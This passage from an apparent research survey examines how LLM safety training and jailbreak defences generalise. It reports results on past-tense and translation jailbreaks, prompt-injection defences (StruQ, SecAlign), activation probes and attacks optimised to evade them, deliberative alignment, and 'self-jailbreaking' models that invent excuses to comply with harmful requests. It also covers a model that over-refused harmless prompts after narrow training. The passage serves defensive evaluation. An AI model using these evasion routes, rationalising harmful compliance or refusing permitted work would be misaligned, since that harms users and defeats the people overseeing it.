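$$\big|\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}\big|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

For any one answer $y$, replacing one distribution with the other changes the average of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2M$ times the TV distance. Averaging over $y$ proves the result. Since $2M$ is the full range of the loss, $\varepsilon=0.1$ means that the two risks differ by at most a tenth of that range.

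The theorem depends on the assumption, and nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ because nobody has $q$. The theorem also covers all harmful answers and everything the diffusion model writes, whereas the training used 100 behaviours and only the prompts that worked best against one model. Hu and colleagues also put no practical limit on the size of $\delta$. Without one, the worst change is equally bad from any starting prompt of the same length, so in theory the choice of prompts would hardly matter. It matters in practice because the search runs for only 20 to 40 steps and its result depends on where it begins.

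Even a very small $\varepsilon$ wouldn't guarantee safety against a rare wording. Suppose that 1% of natural prompts for each harmful answer are in the past tense, and that the diffusion model never generates them but is otherwise perfect. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The bound holds and the population risk can be low, but the language model may still fail on every past-tense prompt. Population risk weights each wording by how often people use it, while an attacker will pick whichever wording works.

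### Results against earlier defences

Hu and colleagues tested their Llama 3 8B model on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours. Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with randomly scrambled letters and capitals. The direct test draws 1,000 answers to the plain request, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. An attack counts as successful if any of its attempts succeeds.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | At least one |
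|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| Mixed, with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Distributional | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

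Distributional training has by far the lowest at-least-one rate, but this lead depends on the inpainting attack. Without it, the rate would be between 4% and 10% for mixed training and between 8% and 18% for distributional training, so mixed training, the older method, would look about as good or better.

The new defence's training prompts were also generated by inpainting. The test behaviours mostly differ from those in training, but the attack family is the same, so it was held out only for the competitors. R2D2 had the same advantage on GCG. The sixth row also suggests this advantage, because training on diffusion prompts without an embedding attack gave the best inpainting result but left the model highly vulnerable to Best-of-N.

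Results on a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, give some evidence of wider gains. PAIR was a held-out attack for that model, and its success rate was 14% after continuous training and 0% after distributional training. The 95% Wilson intervals (8.5% to 22% and 0% to 3.7%) don't overlap. But mixed training also reduced PAIR's success rate to 2%, so this result doesn't distinguish distributional training from mixed training, its closest rival.

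The experiments that vary the training data come closer to isolating a cause. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the inpainting success rate from 54% to 22%. The prompts' effectiveness mattered even more than their number. At similar levels of helpfulness, models trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted inpainting on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on only one of the most effective prompts per behaviour resulted in resistance on 46%.

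The paper opens with the failures of safety training on past-tense and translated prompts, and gives a plausible reason for them. None of the tests used such prompts, so it is still unknown whether distributional training fixes either failure.

### In distribution or out of it?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion call past-tense examples "out-of-distribution compared to the refusal examples used for fine-tuning". Hu and colleagues call past-tense and translated prompts "simple in-distribution exploits" in their abstract, but in their introduction they describe the same prompts as "just outside the distribution observed during training".

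These statements are compatible because "distribution" means something different in each. Past-tense requests are outside the set of refusal examples but within the range of things people ordinarily write.

The choice of reference changes what a failure means. If the reference is the refusal examples, the training worked on what it covered but failed to transfer. A low attack success rate on direct requests is still a good estimate for direct requests, and the developer's next job is to add the missing wording. If the reference is ordinary language, the training examples were a poor sample of it. If the test requests came in the same few wordings, they were a poor sample too, and the low attack success rate on them was never an estimate of how the model would behave in use.

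The first reading is more useful for diagnosing what went wrong in training, but the second is better for judging a claim that a model is safe to deploy. People ask about the past all the time, so a developer can't reasonably treat such requests as unusual.

The two papers disagree substantively about translation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, citing earlier studies, say that refusal training generalises to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages, while different tenses need different representations. Hu and colleagues count translation, like tense, as a case where refusal training fails to generalise.

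### Translation as a held-out wording

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach produced the best-known evidence of failure by translating harmful English prompts and sending them to GPT-4. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the attack succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little text for models to learn from, and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. That result could support either side of the disagreement.

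Translation alone now draws harmful answers from some commercial models much less often. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent single-turn prompts in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models from five companies. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had given harmful answers 83.49% of the time to Kiswahili prompts from the same dataset.

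Marx and Dunaiski are probably right to credit better safeguards, but the two tests aren't identical. Theirs uses only the 47 prompts that machine translation preserved best. With so few prompts, the 95% interval for DeepSeek's 17.4% is about 9% to 31%.

A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the translation failed. When Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated conversations from successful human attacks in Li and colleagues' study, the models gave harmful answers less often in isiXhosa (46%) and isiZulu (49%) than in English (73%), but they also produced more gibberish and irrelevant replies. Gibberish counts as a failed attack, though it is weak evidence of a model's willingness to refuse.

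Native speakers then corrected the opening message and carried on the conversations themselves, which raised the rates by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had weakened the attacks. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate. The speakers could adapt to the model's replies, which may account for much of the gain in every language.

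A larger test on newer models shows that translation can reverse a ranking. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 HarmBench behaviours into prompts in 59 languages besides English. They sent them to recent open models and averaged the attack success rate over languages:

| Model | Original English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |
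| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |

On HarmBench requests in English, Olmo has a perfect score and Llama has the worst of the six models, but after translation Olmo has the worst score and Llama does much better. The order of these two models also reversed on a second set of 500 requests, so the result is unlikely to be specific to HarmBench.

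The researchers also swapped the harmful terms and paraphrased the prompts, so language wasn't the only change. But they built some English prompts in the same way, which allows a cleaner comparison on smaller models. Attacks on Olmo 3 7B succeeded 2.2% of the time in English and 15.1% in other languages, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no gap on these requests, with rates of 10.7% and 10.5%.

The gap also does not simply follow the amount of text available in each language. Before safety training, Olmo 3 7B failed on 38.6% of prompts in Korean and 35.0% in Slovak, but on only 5.8% in Amharic, which has far less text. Perhaps its Amharic was too poor to produce a harmful answer. After safety training, its failure rate in Amharic rose to 23.1%, while the rates for most other languages fell sharply.

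That safety training also tested generalisation to new languages directly. Neuwinger and colleagues trained on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, then tested on 16 others, using HarmBench requests that weren't part of the training set:

| Model | Trained languages, before and after | New languages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% to 1.1% | 11.0% to 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% to 2.8% | 15.1% to 3.3% |
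| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% to 2.0% | 16.0% to 2.1% |

The trained languages in the table exclude English. Some of the new languages are easy cases because they are closely related to trained ones, as Bosnian is to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque and Georgian improved about as much on Apertus, from 13.7% to 1.7% and 1.3%. Hausa improved least, from 11.1% to 6.9%. Training on many languages can therefore protect others that the developer left out, which supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's more optimistic view of translation. On Olmo, however, it also raised refusals of closely matched harmless prompts from 2.7% to 19.8%.

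### Tense and language together

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, retested tense on models that were current at the end of 2025, and crossed it with language. They wrote 60 requests about harms familiar in West Africa, including fraud and election interference, and put each into English and Hausa in several tenses. The attack success rates were:

| Model and language | Past | Present | Future |
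|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, English | 83.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.1, Hausa | 85.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 91.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Hausa | 83.3% | 66.7% | 51.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, English | 85.0% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, Hausa | 78.3% | 51.7% | 23.3% |

The past tense was the most successful of the three tenses in every row, more than a year after Andriushchenko and Flammarion published their attack. It averaged 84.4%, compared with 60.0% for the present and 42.8% for the future.

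The high rates for the present tense make this a different kind of test from the 2024 one, where direct requests almost never worked. Many of the requests concern topics such as cheating in exams, which models may be less likely to refuse than JailbreakBench's behaviours. An account of how students used to cheat is also hard for any judge to classify.

Putting requests in the future tense now seems to make attacks less successful, whereas in 2024 it made them more successful. The number of attempts may explain part of this change, because the 2024 study allowed 20 rewordings and the newer one used a single version of each prompt.

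GPT-5.1's results show why a tester can't measure the effects of tense and language separately and add them up. Switching from English to Hausa raised the attack success rate by nearly 32 points in the present tense but by less than 2 in the past tense, where most attacks already worked in English. Someone who tested languages only with past-tense prompts would have found almost no difference between the two.

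Said and Sani also report that Claude is safer in Hausa than in English. The difference over all their prompts is 7.5 points, which could be chance, since the margin of error is about 9 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. GPT-5.1 is safer in English by 14.6 points overall, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

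## Holding out requests, harm categories, tasks or datasets

The past-tense experiment on GPT-3.5 split the requests at random, so the test requests were new but of a familiar kind. A tester can also hold out a whole category of harm, a task, or a dataset that someone else built. Several methods that performed almost perfectly on familiar material did much worse when testers held out more than individual requests.

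### What each split removes

| What the tester holds out | What training and test can still share |
|---|---|
| Individual requests | Topics, phrasing, format and authors |
| A category of harm | Phrasing, format and authors |
| A task | The form of the attack and the layout of the prompt |
| A dataset built by other people | Topics, and any examples that both teams took from the same source |

Holding out requests is easy. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that use tools, trains them to refuse 80 HarmBench behaviours and tests them on 296 others. It also leaves tools out of the training examples, so the test differs from training in the task as well as the requests.

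Holding out a category takes more care because categories overlap. A request for help with hacking a bank, for example, falls under both cybercrime and fraud. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tests transfer from one category to another. The researchers had a language model label each training request with every category it fitted. They then dropped the requests that also fitted the test category, checked the rest by hand, and filtered the test requests in the same way.

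The rows of the table aren't strictly in order of difficulty. A new dataset may cover exactly the same harms as an old one, and the requests in a new category may be phrased just like the old ones if the same authors wrote both.

### Circuit breakers trained on one category of harm

Zou and colleagues divided their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each, and tested every model on all six. They averaged the attack success rate over six attacks.

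Attacks rarely succeeded in the category a model had trained on. Protection in other categories depended largely on how close they were to the training data. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, transferred better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. Changing the category made less difference for Mistral.

This design isolates the effect of training content well because the attacks and the method stay the same. It also shows whether a category is simply hard to defend, since the model trained on that category would then do badly there too. The advantage of broad categories is harder to interpret. Cybercrime is itself illegal, so the broad category may include some of the same kinds of request, and part of the apparent transfer may come from training on similar material.

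The category experiment varied the content and kept the attacks fixed, so it can't refute Zou and colleagues' claim that protection doesn't depend on the attack. But it narrows the claim, because even if the choice of attack made no difference, a developer would still have to cover every kind of harmful output, and an attacker could look for kinds missing from the training data.

Safety training on one narrow category of harm can appear to transfer almost perfectly to others because the model has become too quick to refuse. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, using only harmful political prompts. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. However, the model also refused 74% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2%. Those prompts contain alarming words or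 topics, so the model had probably learned to refuse anything that looked dangerous. Training with a similar recipe on general harmful prompts left an average of 5.6% of responses unsafe on the same benchmarks, but the model refused only 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

### New tasks for StruQ and SecAlign

In a prompt injection test, both the user's task and the attacker's task can be new to the model. StruQ trains a model to follow instructions only from a marked part of the prompt and to ignore any that appear in the data. SecAlign has the same aim but uses preference training, which teaches the model to favour desirable responses over undesirable ones when the data contains injected instructions.

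The papers introducing the StruQ and SecAlign defences reported success rates close to zero for attacks built from fixed templates. For GCG, they reported 4% against StruQ and 0% against SecAlign. Most of this evidence came from tests that used the same injected instruction, which told the model to print a particular word.

In May 2025, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, retested the released Llama 3 8B versions. They drew both the user's task and the attacker's from seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and then did the same with exam questions from MMLU. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model carried out the attacker's task:

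| Attack and tasks | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template attack, seven language tasks | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Template attack, exam questions | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GCG, seven language tasks | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| GCG, exam questions | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Both defences still remove most of the template attack's effect. Some of the remaining effect on the exam questions may be coincidence, because a model that ignores the injected question but gets its own question wrong will sometimes give the attacker's answer.

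The change is much larger with GCG. Jia and colleagues ran GCG on only 25 test cases to save computation, but the 95% Wilson interval for SecAlign's score of 0.72 is still 0.52 to 0.86. A version of GCG fitted to the defences' own markers raised StruQ's score to 1.00 on both sets of tasks, and SecAlign's to 0.46 on one and 0.88 on the other.

The jump may have causes besides the greater variety of tasks. Beyer and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3.1 showed that GCG's results depend heavily on its settings. The new targets may also be easier, because making a model change one exam answer to another, or "spam" to "not spam", is probably easier than making it print a word it had no reason to use. The cleanest check would be to run one GCG set-up on the same models, once with the original instruction and once with the varied ones.

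Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with its Instruction Hierarchy method to put high-priority instructions above those found in data. Under the template attack, the model scored 0.68 on the attacker's language tasks and 0.75 on the attacker's exam questions, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 when it did such tasks for the user. It did the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's, so it appears to have hardly resisted the attack, at least in this test's prompt layout.

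The StruQ and SecAlign papers had also reported little loss of usefulness, based on a language model's comparison of their models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Jia and colleagues found a larger loss when they used the original Llama 3 for comparison. StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%, where equal quality would give about 50%. On the seven language tasks without any attack, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

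In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticise tests that rely on generic injected instructions. They had a language model write a new instruction to suit each document, with goals such as phishing or advertising, and found that defences that worked on some tasks failed on others.

### Activation probes on unfamiliar datasets

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. The simplest kind is linear. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

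$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The system raises an alarm when $p$ passes a chosen threshold. A probe adds very little computation, because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data as their circuit breakers. The probe checked every token of the answer, and the system replaced the whole answer with a refusal if any token crossed the threshold. They set the threshold so that probes and circuit breakers refused about the same share of ordinary conversations. The average attack success rates over five test conditions were:

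| Model | No defence | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The neural-network probe comes close to circuit breakers on Mistral, and beats them on hand-written jailbreaks and the embedding attack. But as Zou and colleagues point out, none of the attackers knew about the probes, so none tried to evade them. Attacks designed to evade a detector can succeed far more often. Attention Tracker, a detector that uses a model's attention patterns, missed none of the template attacks on Jia and colleagues' seven language tasks. It missed 66% of attacks when they optimised the attack to evade it, and 96% when they could also alter the injected instruction.

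Probes can fail badly on a new dataset even without an attacker. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models, using one malicious and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on unseen examples from the same datasets, but the same probes recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

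Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones, keeping the sentence structure. The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts malicious. After GPT-4o rephrased the prompts, the probes classified most of them correctly, so the probes had evidently relied on phrasing. Zou and colleagues' probes did much better on HarmBench, perhaps because they also read the model's answer, whereas Wang and colleagues' read only the end of the request.

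*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared two ways of testing on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and harmless text. Leave-one-dataset-out testing involves training on every dataset except one, testing on that one, and repeating until each has been held out. Ordinary cross-validation splits the examples at random, so every dataset appears in both training and test.

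The measure is AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one:

| Model under the probe | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the probe puts about 4 in every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order under the random split and 88 in every 1,000 on a new dataset.

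Dataset style is a plausible explanation for the gap, but the evidence is mixed. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could get the right answer just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. However, five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes also showed an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. In a probe that used more interpretable features, deleting 14 that looked like dataset shortcuts hardly changed the AUC, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

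Some of the gap may also come from how the AUC is calculated. It combines the scores of 17 separately trained probes into one ranking, so differences in scale between probes can lower it even when each probe works reasonably well. A related problem is that a detector can rank new examples perfectly and still miss most attacks because of where its threshold is set. Attention Tracker had an AUC of 1.00 on both of Jia and colleagues' benchmarks, but at its threshold it missed none of the attacks on the language tasks and 69% of those on the exam questions.

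David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, reduced the scale problem by comparing each dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones. They also improved transfer without new training data. Before reading the activations, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message. This raised Llama 3.1's AUC on held-out HarmBench from about 0.81 to 0.91. The average gain over nine datasets was smaller, at 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen. On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". A poor result on a held-out dataset can therefore partly reflect how the tester reads the activations.

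### Telling novelty from difficulty

The right split depends on the claim. Holding out individual requests is enough if a company expects more requests of the kind it trained on. Testing a claim to stop unforeseen attacks or harmful requests in general requires holding out whole harm categories, tasks or datasets, especially when the same people wrote the training and test examples. But a new category or dataset may also be harder than the old one, and then the score would drop even if the method generalised perfectly.

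The two effects can be separated by training a second time with the new group included. Write $e(g\mid T)$ for the error rate on group $g$ after training on $T$. If $A$ is the original training group and $g$ is the new one, then

$$e(g\mid A)-e(A\mid A)=\underbrace{e(g\mid A)-e(g\mid A\cup g)}_{\text{novelty}}+\underbrace{e(g\mid A\cup g)-e(A\mid A)}_{\text{difficulty}}.$$

In every term, the test examples themselves stay out of training.

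In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One design missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of attacks buried in very long prompts, a difference of 77.9 points. When its training included long prompts, it missed only 1.3% of the long attacks. Novelty therefore accounts for 86.5 points of the difference and difficulty for −8.6. The difficulty figure is negative because the long attacks were easier to detect than the short ones once the probe had trained on long prompts. The retrained probe also flagged more long harmless prompts by mistake, but still only 1.2% of them.

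The same probe missed 35.9% of multi-turn attacks, although its original training had included some. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreak templates, which its training had not included. A test on new material is therefore not always harder than a test on familiar material.

Fomin's results allow a similar comparison for six datasets. The middle column shows accuracy when the training data included other examples from the same dataset. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

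| Dataset | Other examples in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Deepset is hard even when the probe is trained on examples from the same source. Qualifire, which looks equally difficult in the last column, is hard mainly because the probe was not trained on examples from that source.

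A coarser split doesn't always make the test harder, either. When Fomin held out whole categories instead of single datasets, accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training no longer included AdvBench when the test was HarmBench, or the reverse. For jailbreaks and injections, removing the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point more than removing one dataset. On one injection dataset, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also removed from training.

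When researchers can't retrain, they can check a test's difficulty in other ways. Wang and colleagues asked three of the underlying models whether each request was harmful. The models answered correctly on at least 96.5% of HarmBench, so the information was available and the probes had failed to use it.

The evidence is less certain for the guard model Qwen3Guard 8B. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that its accuracy was 91% on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 34% on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy of the guards in the study and the largest drop, which suggests that it had fitted the public benchmarks unusually closely, though the new prompts may simply be harder.

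In some cases, more training data may not help. Geng and colleagues point out that when the attacker's task matches the user's, as when both concern the answer to the same question, a prompt injection can amount to planting false information in the document. A defence based on detecting out-of-place instructions may then have nothing to detect. Its failure on such a task is weak evidence of how well its training transfers to tasks where the injected instruction stands out.

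## Methods that train models to reason about a written specification

Probes and refusal-trained models learn the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples, so their performance depends heavily on which examples the developer collected. Specification reasoning teaches the model the rules themselves. A model that can recall a rule and determine whether it covers a request should handle requests unlike any in its training much better. OpenAI introduced its version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it on its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1.

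### Deliberative alignment, step by step

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) and the accompanying paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) blame two features of ordinary safety training for many jailbreaks and needless refusals. Models had to answer at once, even in hard cases, and they had to guess the developer's standards from labelled examples. The new method works as follows:

1. The developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. Before answering, such a model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought.
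2. They give this model requests sorted by safety category, together with the written rules for each category, and collect its reasoning and answers. A grader model that also has the rules filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers that remain.
4. They apply reinforcement learning. The model answers without the rules in its prompt, and a grader that has the rules rewards answers that follow them.

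Let $x$ be a request, $s$ the rules for its category, $c$ the reasoning and $a$ the answer. Steps 2 and 3 are then

$$(c,a)\sim G_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid s,x),\qquad \min_\theta\;-\mathbb E\big[\log G_\theta(c,a\mid x)\big].$$

The rules $s$ influence the examples but are missing from the prompt during fine-tuning, so the model has to store something about the rules in its weights to reproduce the examples. It might store the rules' content and how to apply them, or only what reasoning about each category usually looks like. Either would lower the loss.

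People write the rules, and models generate all the reasoning and answers. Guan and colleagues want models to be "right for the right reasons". They found that fine-tuning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines its reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, a user disguises a harmful request with a letter-substitution cipher. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the relevant policy and refuses.

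In OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, o1 best combined resistance to StrongREJECT jailbreaks with willingness to answer XSTest's harmless prompts. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed those jailbreaks against models that weren't trained to reason about a written specification. The attacks were new to o1, but nobody had adapted them to that kind of model. Rewording harmful requests in the past tense, which doesn't target the model's reasoning, still raised the attack success rate on o1-preview from 2% to 78%.

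### Leaving languages and encodings out of training

Guan and colleagues left some languages and encodings out of the safety training and then tested the model on them. They report that the model generalised strongly.

This split holds out the wording of requests, and a reasoning model can often undo a change in wording before it decides how to respond. Once o1 has decoded a cipher or translated a sentence, it has a plain English request of a familiar kind. It may therefore succeed by combining a general ability to decode with a habit of refusing such requests. This gives it an advantage over models that have to answer immediately, but it can do this without applying a rule to a new sort of case.

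*Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the analogy of a network that learns to recognise forks. A photo of a similar fork under familiar conditions is a mild test, while a wooden fork with two tines, seen from an unusual angle, is a much harder one. The essay considers most safety evaluations closer to the mild test. A familiar request in a new language is probably a mild test too, at least for a model that knows the language well.

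Encodings cause the opposite problem with weaker models, which may be unable to read them. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers with and without reasoning, and with and without safety examples. The attack success rates were:

| Fine-tuning data | Direct requests | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Other languages |
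|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 69.8% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 2.5% | 64.1% |
| Plain answers, with safety | 43.9% | 31.9% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 50.3% |
| Reasoned answers | 63.4% | 52.7% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 30.1% |
| Reasoned answers, with safety | 14.1% | 11.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% | 7.8% |

Before any of this training, encoded requests succeeded 0.7% of the time and direct ones 78.2%. The model presumably couldn't decode the encoded requests, so the encoding column provides almost no evidence about safety.

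The other columns are good evidence that reasoning helps. When training included safety examples, adding reasoning cut the rate from 43.9% to 14.1% for direct requests and from 50.3% to 7.8% for other languages. For direct requests, reasoning and safety examples together lowered the rate by far more than the sum of their separate effects. For other languages, reasoned answers without safety examples accounted for 34 of the 56 points of improvement. The reasoned examples also contain more text, so the model had more to learn from, and the comparison is a more direct measure of the value of reasoning than of transfer to wordings left out of training.

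A small experiment suggests, however, that models may not learn rules they can apply in any language. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples whose reasoning refers to AI companies' usage policies. The requests were translated, first with the reasoning left in English and then with the reasoning translated too. Multilingual training improved safety on both benchmarks, and translating the reasoning improved it further. If the model had learned such rules, the language of its worked examples should have mattered less. But the translations came from a small model, and training examples that mixed languages awkwardly could have had the same effect.

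### What happens when reasoning training leaves out safety

Learning to reason can also make a model less safe. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared models that already refused harmful requests with versions that developers had trained further on harmless reasoning, mostly in maths and code. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Attack success rates on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests rose from below 5% to between 60% and 95% after this training.

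Yong and Bach tested the models without a jailbreak, using requests of a kind that the original models refused, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the failures. In 20% to 60% of the cases where the models complied, their reasoning contained an excuse, such as the assumption that someone asking how to steal card details was a security tester. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking.

The models could still recognise harmful requests. In over 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, their reasoning identified the request as harmful or illegal before finding a reason to comply. When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. A classification test would have made the models look very safe, even though they complied most of the time.

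To test whether the excuses had an effect, Yong and Bach paused the reasoning at an excuse and regenerated that sentence until it contained none. They measured the model's activations along two directions, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the request seemed. Across 102 cases, the excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed neither by more than 0.2. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" after an excuse also produced more refusals.

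A small amount of safety training repaired most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained one 7-billion-parameter model with 50 STAR-1 examples mixed into its 1,000 reasoning examples. The retrained model refused over 95% of requests on their safety benchmarks without losing reasoning ability. Fifty examples can hardly teach a full set of rules, so they more likely restored the model's use of knowledge it already had.

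The repaired model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused in those cases. Yong and Bach tested usefulness mainly with science and maths questions, which don't measure whether the model had also started refusing harmless requests.

### Safety reasoning learned from another model

In OpenAI's version, a model learns from reasoning it generated itself. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, instead used reasoning models to teach smaller models that had no reasoning training. They combined seven teachers with six students, then tested the students on three jailbreak benchmarks that didn't overlap with the training data.

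Larger teachers gave safer answers on the training requests but didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers could greatly reduce a student's general ability. Qwen2.5 14B lost 48% to 57% of its usefulness score after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

The training did help against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 88% to 68% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5 7B. The rates are all even numbers, which suggests that the test used about 50 requests. In that case, the drop is 20 points, give or take 16, for Llama and 50 points, give or take 17, for Qwen. The starting models hadn't received the extra safety examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

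Pathmanathan and Huang also sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For a significant share of the requests where a single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The student models could often produce safe responses but did not do so reliably.

Pathmanathan and Huang traced the unsafe responses to the model from before the safety training. Unsafe responses tended to have more similar activations in the old and new models, so they selected the one of the eight responses with the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' activations at its last token.

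Choosing among responses cut attack success rates by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on the three benchmarks, relative to the rates after deliberative alignment. It also lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 11.4% on MMLU. It still reduced attack success after reinforcement learning, so that stage hadn't removed the old behaviour either.

The same selection hardly helped models with ordinary instruction tuning, where the average reductions ranged from −0.5% to 2.3%. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest the instability may come from adding reasoning to a model. The same classifier, Llama Guard 3, filtered the training data, supplied the reward and scored the tests, so the student models may have learned some of its quirks.

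Ordinary refusal training can also leave models with safety knowledge they don't use. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports large safety gains from sampling several responses and keeping the best, and attributes failures on unfamiliar attacks to superficial shortcuts. It instead trains models to reason from guidelines, which generalised better to unseen attacks.

### Does the written reasoning make the decision?

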